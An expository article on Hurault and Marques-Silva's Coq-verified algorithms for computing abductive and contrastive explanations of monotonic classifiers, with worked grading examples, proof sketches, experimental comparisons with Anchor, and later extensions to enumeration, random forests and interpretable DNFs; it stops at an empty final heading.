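# João Marques-Silva and Aurélie Hurault on proving explanation algorithms correct in Coq

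## Logic-based explanations and the 2021 algorithms for monotonic classifiers

In 2023 Aurélie Hurault and João Marques-Silva, computer scientists then at the research institute IRIT in Toulouse, published a machine-checked proof that certain programs for explaining machine-learning decisions give correct explanations (*Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI*). They wrote the proof in Coq, a program for checking mathematical arguments, and obtained from it running code that computes the explanations. Marques-Silva has since moved to the University of Lleida as a research professor of the Catalan institution ICREA (ICREA, *Marques Silva, Joao*).

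This work belongs to explainable AI, a field that tries to show people why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Most of the field's popular tools do not guarantee that their explanations are true of the model. In *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, Marques-Silva (2022) gives the example of an explanation that fits a declined loan application and an approved one equally well, so a customer who received it would learn nothing about the refusal. Researchers in logic-based (or formal) explainability first define in logic what an explanation is, and then look for algorithms whose output meets that definition.

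### What counts as an explanation

In this literature, a classifier is a function κ defined on m features, numbered 1 to m. Each feature has its own domain of possible values, and the feature space 𝔽 is the set of all combinations of these values. The function κ assigns a class to every point x = (x₁, …, xₘ) in 𝔽. The definitions are the same whether κ is a neural network, a decision tree or a formula written by hand. An instance is a point v together with its class κ(v), such as a loan application and the bank's decision on it.

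Someone who asks why v got its class is asking for an abductive explanation, or AXp. This is a set S of features whose values in the instance guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are:

∀x ∈ 𝔽 : (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = κ(v)

The set of all features always meets this condition, since fixing them all leaves only v itself, but that set is useless as an explanation. The definition therefore also requires S to be minimal, meaning that removing any feature from S breaks the guarantee.

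The companion notion is the contrastive explanation, or CXp, for someone who asks why the prediction was not something else. It is a set T of features such that changing only their values can change the prediction:

∃x ∈ 𝔽 : (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside T) and κ(x) ≠ κ(v)

Again T must be minimal. Two groups arrived at the first of these ideas separately. Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced "PI-explanations" for binary classifiers in 2018, and Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev and Nina Narodytska introduced AXps for classifiers in general in 2019. Marques-Silva (2026) notes in *Trustable Explainable AI* that the two definitions are equivalent.

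An AXp is minimal in the sense that removing any feature leaves a set that no longer guarantees the prediction, though the same instance may have another AXp with fewer features. This is much easier to check than whether an AXp is the smallest possible. If a set of features guarantees the prediction, so does any set that contains it, so a program testing whether S is minimal need only try removing one feature at a time, instead of going through all the subsets of S.

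The price of asking for the smallest set can be steep. According to *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023), finding a smallest explanation remains intractable even for neural networks that compute monotonic Boolean functions, where an explanation that is merely minimal takes polynomial time. (The hardness proofs use networks with step activations. With activation functions that are continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere, such as ReLU, the smallest explanation also takes only polynomial time.)

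### LIME, SHAP and Anchor

Among the best-known explainers, LIME and SHAP give each feature a score. LIME uses sampling to fit a linear model that approximates the complex one, and reports the linear model's coefficients as the importance of each feature. SHAP bases its scores on Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint gain among players, and treats the features as the players. It approximates these values because exact ones are impractical to compute for most models. Anchor (also called Anchors) also relies on sampling, but it comes closer to an AXp because it returns a set of features meant to account for the prediction. In *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024), Marques-Silva classifies LIME and SHAP as feature attribution and Anchor as feature selection.

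The main objection from researchers who use formal methods is that a sample can miss the one combination of values on which the explanation fails. Marques-Silva builds the competing tools and so has a stake in the comparison, but the objection is not confined to one group. *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks* cites Darwiche, as well as Blanc, Lange and Tan, for the same criticism.

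Sampling has a large practical advantage, because LIME, SHAP and Anchor only need to run the model and so work on any model. Many formal explainers have to translate the model into logic and pass the formulas to an automated reasoner such as a SAT solver (a program that decides whether a propositional formula can be made true). This approach has worked poorly for large neural networks. The first experiments with plain AXps for neural networks appeared in 2019, and Marques-Silva concedes that there has been no observable improvement since. Monotonic classifiers are attractive partly because an explainer can treat them as black boxes and still give a guarantee.

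### Proof assistants and extraction

A definition in logic can also serve as a specification, a formal statement of what a correct output is, and people can then try to prove that a program always meets it. They can write the definitions and the proof in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step. One proof assistant, Coq, has been used to certify the CompCert compiler and to fully formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem in group theory, according to OCaml's *The Rocq Prover with Stdlib*. Coq is now called Rocq, and the name change was completed with version 9.0, released on 12 March 2025 (Rocq Prover, 2025). Algorithms written in Coq can be translated automatically into ordinary OCaml, Haskell or Scheme code through a process called extraction, which drops the purely logical parts and keeps the parts that compute. Extraction requires some caution, according to the Rocq Prover manual.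 For example, users who choose to represent Coq's unbounded natural numbers with OCaml's machine integers are responsible for making sure that no number grows too large.

### Monotonic classifiers

In many applications people want a model in which raising an input never lowers the output. All else being equal, a student who does better in the exam should not end up with a worse grade. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers*, make this precise as follows. The classes have an order, c₁ ≼ c₂ ≼ … ≼ c_M, and each feature i has a smallest value λ(i) and a largest value μ(i). For two points a and b, write a ≤ b if aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every feature. The classifier is monotonic if

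a ≤ b implies κ(a) ≼ κ(b).

For most classifiers, checking that a set S of features guarantees the prediction would mean trying every way of filling in the features outside S, and with real-valued features there are infinitely many. For a monotonic classifier, it is enough to check two points. Both keep v's values on S, but vL sets every other feature to its minimum and vU sets every other feature to its maximum. Every point that agrees with v on S lies between vL and vU, so its class lies between κ(vL) and κ(vU). If those two classes are equal, all these points have the same class, and S guarantees the prediction.

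The algorithm findAXp applies this test to one feature after another.

1. Start with vL and vU both equal to v. Nothing is free yet, so the two classes agree.
2. Take the next feature i and free it, which means setting it to λ(i) in vL and to μ(i) in vU.
3. Run the classifier on both points and compare κ(vL) with κ(vU).
4. If the classes agree, leave i free and drop it from the explanation. If they differ, fix i again by restoring vᵢ in both points, and put i in the explanation.
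5. Repeat from step 2 until no feature is left, then return the features that stayed fixed.

The companion algorithm, findCXp, works in the opposite direction. It starts with every feature free, so vL holds all the minima and vU all the maxima, and then fixes one feature at a time at its value in v. If κ(vL) ≠ κ(vU) after this step, the prediction can still change and the feature stays fixed. If the classes are equal, the algorithm frees the feature again and adds it to the explanation.

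The 2021 pseudocode for findCXp relies on the starting values to ensure that κ(vL) ≠ κ(vU), which they do only if the classifier is not constant. A constant classifier has no CXps, since changing the input never changes the predicted class. In the later lecture notes, Marques-Silva requires κ to be non-constant in the definition of a classifier.

Both algorithms process each feature once and call the classifier twice each time, so their running time is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the time of one prediction. A correctness proof has to show, among other things, that this single pass is enough to reach a minimal set, and Hurault and Marques-Silva prove this in Coq. By contrast, the earlier method of Shih, Choi and Darwiche for monotonic Bayesian networks first compiles the network into a decision diagram, which takes exponential time and space in the worst case.

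The algorithms assume monotonicity without checking it. They query the classifier for only two classes per feature, and if findAXp is run on a classifier that is not monotonic, the result may be wrong without any warning. A doctoral project description, IRIT's *Abstract Interpretation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AI4XAI)* (2024), calls the assumption "rather strong" and proposes to verify it by analysing the classifier's internals. In 2021 Marques-Silva and colleagues conjectured that relaxing full monotonicity would make explanations intractable, but the 2023 paper extends the same algorithms to a larger family, the stable classifiers.

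### A student's grade, step by step

Marques-Silva and colleagues illustrate the algorithms with a classifier that turns four marks, each from 0 to 10, into a grade. The marks are for a quiz (Q), an exam (X), homework (H) and an optional research project (R), which counts as 0 if the student does not take it. The score is

max(0.3 × Q + 0.6 × X + 0.1 × H, R)

and the grade is A from a score of 9, B from 7, C from 5, D from 4, E from 2, and F below that. Raising any mark can only raise the score, so the classifier is monotonic.

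One student has Q = 10, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 0. The score is 3 + 6 + 0.5 = 9.5 and the grade an A. Why an A? Taking the features in the order Q, X, H, R, findAXp goes through these steps:

| Feature freed | vL | Result at vL | vU | Result at vU | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | (0, 10, 5, 0) | 6.5, C | (10, 10, 5, 0) | 9.5, A | fix again |
| X | (10, 0, 5, 0) | 3.5, E | (10, 10, 5, 0) | 9.5, A | fix again |
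| H | (10, 10, 0, 0) | 9.0, A | (10, 10, 10, 0) | 10.0, A | leave free |
| R | (10, 10, 0, 0) | 9.0, A | (10, 10, 10, 10) | 10.0, A | leave free |

(The trace printed in the 2021 paper, and reprinted in the 2022 lecture notes, still has H at 5 in the upper point when the algorithm frees it. It should be 10, as here; the decision is the same.)

After eight calls to the classifier, the answer is {Q, X}. A student with full marks in the quiz and the exam gets an A regardless of the homework and project marks. Homework carries a tenth of the weighted score and added half a point here, but it is not in the explanation because an AXp includes only the features needed to guarantee the prediction, not everything that contributed to it. With a homework mark of zero, the score would be exactly 9, just enough for an A. If the threshold were 9.1, findAXp would have to keep H.

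For the same student, findCXp starts from (0, 0, 0, 0), which gets an F, and (10, 10, 10, 10), which gets an A. Fixing Q at 10 raises the lower point's score to 3, an E, so the grade can still change and Q stays fixed. Fixing X at 10 as well would raise that score to 9, giving both points an A, so X has to be free. With X free, H can stay fixed at 5 and R at 0, since the lower point scores 3.5 and the upper one still gets an A. The result is {X}, which means that a lower exam mark alone could have changed the student's grade. The paper demonstrates this by setting X to 0, which gives an E, but a CXp doesn't specify how far a feature has to change, and a 9 in the exam would already have lowered the score to 8.9 and the grade to a B.

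The quiz alone could also have lost the student the A, so {Q} is the only other CXp, and findCXp would have found it by starting with X. The single AXp, {Q, X}, shares Q with one CXp and X with the other, and it needs both features to do so. For any instance, the AXps are exactly the minimal sets that share a feature with every CXp, and vice versa. A third algorithm in the 2021 paper uses this relation and a SAT solver to list all the explanations of an instance.

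The order of the features can also affect AXps, though it does not for this student. Suppose another student has 10 in everything. If findAXp starts with the quiz, it can free Q, X and H in turn, because the project mark of 10 is enough for an A by itself, and the result is {R}. If it starts with the project, it frees R and ends up with {Q, X}. Both sets are AXps, since no feature can be removed from either, but when the algorithm returns {Q, X} it does not indicate that a smaller AXp exists.

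### The 2021 experiments

Marques-Silva and colleagues built the algorithms into a tool called MonoXP and tested it on a laptop. The trials were small because few monotonic classifiers were publicly available. In the first trial, MonoXP listed all AXps and CXps for 100 instances of a data set on car fuel consumption and 69 instances of a monotonic subset of the Pima diabetes data. The classifier for the fuel data was a neural network that a tool named COMET had made monotonic, and the classifier for the Pima data was a tree ensemble. An instance took about 106 seconds on average for the fuel data and 16 for the Pima data, with 99.99% and 99.54% of that time spent running the classifiers. The explainer itself therefore takes very little time, but producing explanations is still slow when the classifier is slow.

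The second trial compared MonoXP with Anchor, again on the Pima data and also on 39 instances from a bankruptcy-risk data set. The bankruptcy data are monotonic only after one instance is removed, and the classifier used on them was a monotonic decision tree.

| | Bankruptcy: Anchor | Bankruptcy: MonoXP | Pima: Anchor | Pima: MonoXP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average calls to the classifier | 1,217 | 24 | 2,967 | 16 |
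| Average time per explanation | 0.11 s | 0.009 s | 11.2 s | 1.8 s |
| Average number of features in an explanation | 2.18 | 2.0 | 1.26 | 1.27 |

MonoXP makes two calls per feature, so its figures correspond to 12 and 8 features. On these two data sets, its explanations were about as short as Anchor's, although a formal guarantee might have required extra features to cover remote cases.

Anchor's explanation failed for 25 of the 39 bankruptcy instances (64.1%) and 13 of the 69 Pima instances (18.8%), meaning that some input matched the explanation but the classifier gave it a different class. A single counterexample is enough to fail this test, even if it is a combination of values that no real firm or patient would ever show, whereas Anchor only looks for conditions that hold for nearly all of the inputs it samples. The experiment did not measure the share of real cases in which Anchor would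 mislead somebody. (AXps must meet the same strict standard, so they may have to include a feature just to rule out an impossible input. In the lecture notes, Marques-Silva treats constraints on the inputs as a topic of ongoing research.) The results do show that a user who takes an Anchor explanation for a guarantee will often be wrong, and on the bankruptcy data more often than not.

These figures also depend on MonoXP being correct. The experimenters checked each explanation from Anchor against the complete list of AXps that MonoXP had computed, so a bug in MonoXP could have made a correct explanation look wrong, or the reverse. In 2021 the algorithms were supported only by arguments on paper, and nobody had proved anything about the code.

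## The 2023 paper and its proof in Coq

Hurault and Marques-Silva supplied a proof two years later. They posted a first version of their paper on the French archive HAL in March 2023, and Hurault presented it that July at Tests and Proofs, a software conference in Leicester. The code they extracted from the proof is a new explainer. The proof does not cover MonoXP, the tool used in the 2021 experiments.

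### Why verify an explainer?

Hurault and Marques-Silva begin their argument for the work with uses of AI in which mistakes can have serious consequences. Slides from ANITI (2023), an AI institute in Toulouse where Marques-Silva held a chair, list decisions about creditworthiness, law enforcement, the running of critical infrastructure and biometric identification as examples. Hurault and Marques-Silva say such uses have led to calls to verify AI systems, including their explanations. They argue that the verification tools need checking too, because these tools are complex programs and complex programs tend to contain errors.

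Few people would dispute that errors do harm in these settings. There are also calls for verification, but they are less specific than the argument requires. In the 2024 survey, Marques-Silva cites the 2019 ethics guidelines of an EU expert group, the EU's AI Act and a US executive order of 2023 (since revoked). These concern the validation and operation of AI models in general, and a rule that a bank must validate its credit model does not require a machine-checked proof of the program that explains it. The view that proof is the right kind of checking is Marques-Silva and Hurault's own. Marques-Silva bases it on past experience with formal methods, and holds that trustable AI requires rigorous definitions, rigorous computation of explanations and certification of the results.

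This experience comes largely from automated reasoning. SAT solvers are heavily optimised, and their developers have long guarded against bugs by having a solver output a certificate, which is evidence for its answer that a separate, simpler program can check. Marques-Silva did work of this kind in 2019 with Luís Cruz-Filipe and Peter Schneider-Kamp, using Coq to verify a SAT solver's solution to a problem about Pythagorean triples. Many formal explainers call SAT solvers and can introduce further errors when they translate the model into logic.

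findAXp does neither of these things. It is a single loop that runs the classifier and compares two classes, so "complex, and so error-prone" hardly describes it. Is a proof in Coq worth the trouble for an algorithm this short?

A sceptic could point out that findAXp is easy to test. There are only 168 monotonic functions of four yes/no features with a yes/no output, including the two constant ones. Each has 16 instances, and findAXp could go through the features in 24 orders. A computer would finish all 64,512 runs in seconds, and a few more lines of code could check every answer against the definition of an AXp.

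Checking a single answer is easy too. In the grading example, findAXp explained the student's A by {Q, X}, full marks in the quiz and the exam. With only these two features fixed, the lowest and highest possible inputs both get an A. The lowest input gets a C with only X fixed and an E with only Q fixed, so neither feature can be dropped. This check takes six calls to the classifier, while findAXp made eight to find the answer. In general, checking an explanation of k features takes 2(k + 1) calls. If the check itself was correct, an explainer that used it could still contain bugs, but they would show up as failed checks rather than false explanations.

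Tests on four yes/no features would miss a mistake that appears only when a feature has three or more values, and classifiers with real-valued features cannot be tested exhaustively. A proof covers every monotonic classifier, whatever the number of features and their domains.

The 2021 paper also gives some reason to distrust arguments on paper, even short ones. The slip in its printed trace was still in the lecture notes a year later. More seriously, the pseudocode for findCXp returns the set of all features when run on a constant classifier, which has no CXps. Marques-Silva and colleagues had non-constant classifiers in mind, so this would rarely matter in practice. But nobody could complete a Coq proof that findCXp always returns a CXp without assuming that the classifier is non-constant or handling the constant case, because the statement is otherwise false.

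Bugs do occur in formal explainers. The developers of PyXAI, a library that explains tree-based models, later corrected how it broke ties in random forests. But PyXAI is much more complicated than findAXp, so its bug is better evidence for verifying explainers in general than for verifying findAXp.

The case for proving findAXp alone correct is therefore modest, but it is stronger if the proof is a first step. Marques-Silva and Hurault call the paper an initial effort, and Marques-Silva writes in the survey that future research will cover other explanations and tools for answering other questions about a model. Hurault now leads a French research project with the same aim. Its explanation programs will each either have a proof of correctness or produce certificates, according to ForML's *Formally Certified Reasoning in Machine Learning*.

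### What a correctness proof has to show

The specification of findAXp follows from the definition of an AXp. For every monotonic classifier κ and every point v, the set S that findAXp returns must satisfy two conditions:

1. Sufficiency: every point x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S has κ(x) = κ(v).
2. Minimality: for every feature j in S, there is a point x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S except possibly j, and κ(x) ≠ κ(v).

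The program must also terminate, because a program that runs forever never returns a wrong answer but is useless. The argument below is a reconstruction in ordinary mathematics, and the Coq proof may arrange the steps differently.

F is the set of features that are free at a given moment, and vL(F) and vU(F) are the lower and upper points that findAXp compares.

The first half of the argument, sufficiency, follows from monotonicity. If vL(F) and vU(F) have the same class, then every point between them, including v, also has that class. Fixing the features outside F therefore guarantees the prediction.

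It remains to show that the two classes are equal when the loop ends. They are equal at the start, when F is empty and both points are v. findAXp then adds a feature to F only if the classes are still equal with that feature free. Otherwise it restores the previous points. So the classes are equal after every pass, including the last. Computer scientists call this kind of statement a loop invariant, and finding the right one is usually the main step in proving a loop correct.

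Minimality is difficult to prove because findAXp considers each feature only once. It keeps a feature j when few others are free, and doesn't check j again after freeing more of them. The proof must therefore show that j can't become unnecessary as more features are freed.

Any feature j that findAXp keeps is still needed in the final set S. Let F be the set of free features when findAXp reached j. It kept j because vL and vU had different classes with F and j free, so at least one of these two points, call it w, has a class other than κ(v). The point w differs from v only on F and j. The algorithm never fixes a feature again after moving on from it, so every feature in F is still free at the end, and w agrees with v on all of S except possibly j. Therefore w is the counterexample that the specification requires.

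In the student's case, findAXp first tried freeing the exam mark with everything else fixed, and found that (10, 0, 5, 0) gets an E. It later freed the homework and project marks, which only enlarged the set of inputs to consider. That set still included (10, 0, 5, 0), so the exam mark had to stay in the explanation.

One such counterexample for each feature in S is enough, since adding features to a set never destroys its guarantee.

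The loop goes through a finite list of features once, so it terminates as long as the classifier always returns an answer. Coq accepts a recursive function only if its definition makes clear that the recursion ends, as it does when the function works through a list one element at a time.

The argument for minimality did not use monotonicity, so if findAXp is run on a non-monotonic classifier, its answer can be wrong only by leaving out features that the guarantee requires. Consider a one-feature classifier that outputs yes at 0 and 2 and no at 1. For the instance 0, findAXp frees the feature, finds a yes at both ends and returns the empty set, which would mean that the classifier outputs yes for every input. Leaving out required features is worse for the user than including unnecessary ones, because it makes the explanation look simpler and more general than it should.

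findCXp instead maintains the invariant κ(vL) ≠ κ(vU), which means that the prediction can still change. The invariant holds at the start for any non-constant monotonic classifier, and findCXp permanently fixes a feature only if the invariant still holds afterwards. At the end, at least one of the two points therefore has a class other than κ(v), and it differs from v only on the features that are still free. findCXp returns these features as the set T.

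T is minimal because every feature j in it is needed. When findCXp tried to fix j, the classes at vL and vU became equal, so by monotonicity no change to the other free features could alter the prediction. Those features include the rest of T, so T without j cannot alter the prediction either. This step requires monotonicity. On other classifiers, if the two starting classes differ, findCXp returns a set that can change the prediction but may include features that contribute nothing.

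### Stable classifiers

In these proofs, monotonicity served only to show that if vL and vU have the same class, so does every point between them. The following condition gives this directly:

if a ≤ x ≤ b and κ(a) = κ(b), then κ(x) = κ(a).

This is presumably what Hurault and Marques-Silva mean by a stable classifier. Once such a classifier leaves a class as feature values rise, it never returns to it. Every monotonic classifier is stable, by the argument just given for sufficiency. Replacing monotonicity with stability doesn't change the rest of the proofs. The algorithms don't change either, because they only check whether two classes are equal, not which is higher.

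The classes of a stable classifier therefore need no order, and there are stable classifiers that are not monotonic under any order. Here is an example, which does not come from the paper. Imagine a clinic that rates two symptoms from 0 to 3 and chooses between sending the patient home (a), two different drugs (b and d) and admission to hospital (c):

| | First symptom 0 | First symptom 1 | First symptom 2 | First symptom 3 |
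|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second symptom 3 | d | c | c | c |
| Second symptom 2 | b | c | c | c |
| Second symptom 1 | a | c | c | c |
| Second symptom 0 | a | a | d | b |

If the first symptom is absent and the second gets worse, the choice goes from home to drug b and then to drug d, so a monotonic order of the classes would have to put b below d. If the second is absent and the first gets worse, the choice goes to drug d before drug b, so the same order would also have to put d below b, which is impossible.

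The classifier is nevertheless stable. Neither b-point is below the other, and the same is true of the two d-points, so no points lie between either pair. The a-points are (0, 0) and two of its immediate neighbours. The c-points are all the points where both symptoms are present, and any point between two of them also has both symptoms.

The example needs four classes. Suppose that every feature has a smallest and a largest value, and call the class of the all-minimum point the bottom class and that of the all-maximum point the top class. If these are the same, stability makes the classifier constant, and so monotonic. If they differ, any point below a point of the bottom class is also in the bottom class, because it lies between the all-minimum point and another point of that class. Likewise, any point above a point of the top class is in the top class. With two classes, this makes the classifier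 monotonic once the bottom class is ranked below the top one, which may mean swapping the labels. A third class can be ranked between them, and the classifier is again monotonic.

For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, the extension to stable classifiers therefore adds only the freedom to label the classes either way round. The same is true for three classes if the user may choose their order. The new cases all have four or more classes, and even a classifier with that many may be monotonic, as the six-class grading example is. The extension is still useful because stability is the more natural condition when the classes have no obvious ranking, as with the two drugs. But monotonicity already covers most cases in the applications that usually motivate this work.

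Stability is a slightly stronger condition than the algorithms require. They compare only pairs of points in which each free feature is at its minimum in one and its maximum in the other. For example, a classifier with a single feature that gives the classes a, b, c, b at the values 0, 1, 2, 3 is not stable, because it gives b at 1 and 3 but not at 2. Yet findAXp is right for all four instances. It keeps the feature because the classes at 0 and 3 differ, and the prediction does depend on that feature.

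### From the proof to a working explainer

A programmer who rewrites a proved algorithm in another language can still introduce a mistake, for instance by restoring only one of the two points after a failed attempt to free a feature. Extraction avoids this manual step because Coq translates the verified function. The default target language is OCaml, according to *Extraction of programs in Objective Caml and Haskell*, a chapter in an older edition of the Coq manual. Hurault and Marques-Silva call the extracted code "confidence code" and use it to compute explanations that are guaranteed to be correct, provided the assumptions behind any such proof hold.

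The guarantee rests on a proof that people write once and Coq checks once. The extracted program then runs without further checking, whereas with certificates somebody has to check a separate one for each answer.

Hurault and Marques-Silva report that their experiments show the approach to be scalable, which is plausible given the structure of the algorithms. The proof and the time needed to check it do not grow with the classifier, and extraction does not change the number of calls to the classifier. Extracted code can be slower than hand-tuned code, but when MonoXP listed all the explanations of an instance in the Pima data, it spent only about 0.07 seconds on anything other than running the classifier, so making that part ten times slower would have added less than a second to the total.

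## Extensions to all explanations and to other models, 2024 to 2026

findAXp and findCXp each return a single explanation, and the 2023 proof goes no further. One of the other questions for which Marques-Silva expects certified tools is what all the explanations of a decision are. Others are about single features. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one AXp, and necessary if it occurs in every AXp. For the student whose only AXp is {Q, X}, the quiz and the exam are necessary, and the homework and the project are irrelevant.

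Much of the later work comes from ForML, a project that Hurault leads with funding from the French National Research Agency. It began with a meeting in Toulouse on 2 April 2024. Its members include Martin Cooper, a co-author of the 2021 paper. At its meetings, Antoine Miné has presented ways to check that a classifier is stable, which is a condition of the 2023 proof. The members plan to look for more families of models that a program can explain efficiently, and then to build explainers backed by proofs or certificates. Proving an explainer correct, as the 2023 work did, is harder when the explainer relies on a SAT solver, which it does when it has to list every explanation.

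### Listing all the explanations

The listing algorithm in the 2021 paper keeps a growing set of clauses, which are conditions on the features that may be free or fixed. It repeats these steps:

1. Ask the SAT solver for a split of the features into free and fixed ones that satisfies every clause so far.
2. Run the classifier on the points vL and vU for this split.
3. If the two classes agree, the fixed features guarantee the prediction and must contain an AXp. Run findAXp from this split to find one. If the classes differ, the free features can change the prediction and must contain a CXp, so run findCXp instead.
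4. Report the explanation and add a clause. After an AXp, at least one of its features must be free in every later split. After a CXp, at least one of its features must be fixed.

The algorithm stops when the solver answers "unsatisfiable", meaning that no split satisfies all the clauses.

In the grading example, this takes four calls to the solver. The student again has Q = 10, X = 10, H = 5 and R = 0. A solver may propose splits in any order, and this is one possible run:

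| Solver call | Free features | Result at vL | Result at vU | Explanation found | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 9.5, A | 9.5, A | AXp {Q, X} | Q or X is free |
| 2 | Q, H, R | 6.0, C | 10.0, A | CXp {Q} | Q is fixed |
| 3 | X | 3.5, E | 9.5, A | CXp {X} | X is fixed |
| 4 | unsatisfiable | | | | |

In the second call the solver freed more features than necessary, and findCXp fixed the homework and project marks again before it reported {Q}.

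Every call except the last produces a new explanation, so the number of calls is the number of AXps plus the number of CXps plus one. This number can be very large even for a simple classifier. For example, if a committee of 21 people decides by majority and everyone votes yes, any 11 votes guarantee the result, which gives 352,716 AXps. Reversing the result would take 11 changed votes, so there are also 352,716 CXps, and listing every explanation would take 705,433 solver calls.

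### Why completeness depends on the solver

A faulty solver cannot put a false explanation on the list. The program runs the two-point test on any split the solver proposes and then runs findAXp or findCXp as usual, so a bad split can at worst produce a duplicate.

A false "unsatisfiable" does more harm, because the program stops too early and nothing on the list looks wrong. For example, the student with 10 in everything has the AXps {R} and {Q, X}. If the list ended after {R}, the project mark would seem necessary for the A, even though full marks in the quiz and the exam would have been enough.

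But if the solver is right, "unsatisfiable" means that the list is complete. If an AXp P were missing, the split that fixes the features in P and frees all the others would satisfy every clause. For each AXp on the list, a clause requires at least one of its features to be free. The split satisfies these clauses because P is minimal and so cannot contain a different AXp. For each CXp on the list, a clause requires at least one of its features to be fixed. The split satisfies these too, since otherwise changing only free features could alter a prediction that P guarantees. A correct solver would therefore not have answered "unsatisfiable". The same argument works for a missing CXp, with "free" and "fixed" exchanged.

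*Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (Contet, Defourné and Hurault, 2025) extended certification from single explanations to the full list of explanations, again for monotonic classifiers. Marques-Silva and colleagues had already proved on paper that the enumeration algorithm is sound and complete.

There are three ways to treat the solver when certifying such a program. The simplest is to assume that its answers are correct, which gives a theorem of the form "if the solver is right, the list is complete". The second is to verify the solver, but this tends to make it slow. The third is to require a certificate from the solver. Only the final "unsatisfiable" needs one, because the explainer can check whether a proposed split satisfies the clauses. For the grading example, the certificate would be very short: Q is fixed, so the first clause requires X to be free, but the last clause requires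 X to be fixed.

Most SAT solvers can already write certificates in standard formats such as DRAT and LRAT, and an LRAT checker has been extracted from Rocq (Flippo, Sidorov and colleagues, *Formally Verified Certification of Constraint Programming Proofs*, 2026). But such a certificate shows only that the clauses contradict each other. If a bug made the explainer add a clause for a set that is not an explanation, the clauses might rule out genuine explanations, and the certificate would still be valid. So someone must also prove findAXp and findCXp correct, or check each listed explanation against its definition.

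### What a verified checker can do

Flippo and colleagues developed their own certificates for constraint programming, in which a solver looks for values that satisfy many kinds of constraints at once, as in scheduling. A proposed solution is easy to check, but a claim that no solution exists is not. Their example has three whole-number variables, with x from 0 to 2 and y and z each 0 or 1, and two constraints:

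5x + 4y ≤ 6 and x + y + z ≥ 3

Here x = 2 breaks the first constraint, x = 1 forces y to be 0 and leaves a sum of at most 2, and x = 0 also leaves a sum of at most 2. The certificate sets out this reasoning in twelve small steps, each with the constraint or earlier steps that justify it.

A checker written and verified in Rocq goes through the steps. Flippo and colleagues say that users need to trust only the specification of the constraint problem, which is about 200 lines of Rocq including comments. In practice, users also have to trust Rocq and the OCaml compiler that turns the checker into a program. On benchmarks from the 2025 MiniZinc Challenge, a competition for constraint solvers, checking a certificate typically took a small fraction of the solving time. Most of the overhead came from processing the solver's output before the check.

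The main advantage of certificates over a verified solver is that developers can keep optimising the solver without redoing a proof. Flippo and colleagues also say that an existing verified solver is too slow to compete with conventional ones. Certificates offer little advantage for findAXp, because the algorithm is short and the classifier takes up almost all the running time. An explainer that depends on a SAT solver would do better to combine certificates for the solver with a proof of the surrounding code.

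### Random forests

The case for a mixture is even stronger for random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, for example by majority vote. A forest is not necessarily stable, so checking two points is no longer enough to tell whether a set of features guarantees the prediction. Izza and Marques-Silva (2021) proved that deciding whether a set is an AXp of a random forest is DP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Problems in the class DP combine a claim that something exists with a claim that something else does not. Deciding whether a set is an AXp has this form because no counterexample may exist while all the set's features are fixed, but one must exist when any of them is freed.

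Izza and Marques-Silva therefore translated the forest into a propositional formula and used a SAT solver. An explainer can still go through the features one at a time, as findAXp does. It frees each feature and uses the solver to check whether some input matches the instance on the features still fixed but gets a different class. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", no such input exists, and the explainer can leave the feature out of the explanation. SAT-based methods of this general kind have worked on fairly complex tree ensembles, despite the worst-case result.

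A wrong "unsatisfiable" answer is more serious here than in the listing algorithm, because it makes the explainer drop a feature that the guarantee requires, so the explanation is false. A certificate for an AXp with k features could consist of one refutation, which shows that the prediction cannot change while all k are fixed, and k counterexamples, one for each feature. A checker could run the forest on the counterexamples directly. The refutation is about the formula, however, so the translation from forest to formula also needs to be proved correct. If the translation misrepresents the forest, a valid refutation can support a false explanation.

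Rosalie Defourné, a postdoctoral researcher in ForML, presented a SAT encoding for explaining random forests at a project meeting in March 2025 and returned to the subject at a later meeting. A developer, rozlynd, also has a public code repository, *Formally Certified Random Forest Explainer*, that aims to provide a certified explainer. rozlynd describes an algorithm defined and proved correct in Coq and then extracted to OCaml, but calls the project a work in progress. So far the extracted program evaluates a forest written into one of its source files. Computing a forest's prediction is much easier than explaining it, so the project is still some way from a certified counterpart to the existing SAT-based explainers.

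### Models with short explanations

Another option is to replace the forest with a model that is easier to explain. In *Interpretable DNFs*, Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) call a classifier interpretable if every decision has an explanation short enough for a person to understand easily. They study formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Such a formula is a list of alternatives, called terms, and each term is a set of simple conditions that must all hold. A k-DNF has at most k conditions in each term.

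Suppose a bank grants a loan to anyone who meets both requirements in at least one of ten separate pairs. This rule is a 2-DNF, and two features are enough to explain an approval. Explaining a refusal takes ten features, because the explanation must include a failed requirement from every pair. Cooper and colleagues therefore require both the classifier and its complement, which gives the opposite answer on every input, to be expressible as k-DNFs, so that negative decisions also have short terms.

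Bousdira, Cooper and Hurault (2026), in *Formally Correct Search for Interpretable DNFs*, provide software that uses a formally verified SAT encoding to search for one family of such models, the nested k-DNFs. An unverified encoding might allow a solution that is not a model of the required kind, which checking the model would reveal, or it might exclude a suitable model, and the search would then fail for no visible reason. In their experiments, nested DNFs were as accurate as random forests. That result depends on the data, not on the verified encoding. If it holds widely, there will be less need to explain forests, and the hard computation would take place once, when somebody builds the model, rather than every time a customer asks for a reason.

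Marques-Silva is sceptical of this general strategy, and wrote in 2026 that proposals to use interpretable models in place of complex ones have been largely discredited. One objection in the survey is that people often take the path through a decision tree as the explanation, though the path can contain any number of redundant features. This objection is weaker against k-DNFs. A term that holds for an instance guarantees the decision and has at most k conditions, including any redundant ones, so it contains an AXp of at most k features. The objection would matter more if good accuracy required a large k.

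### The limit at neural networks

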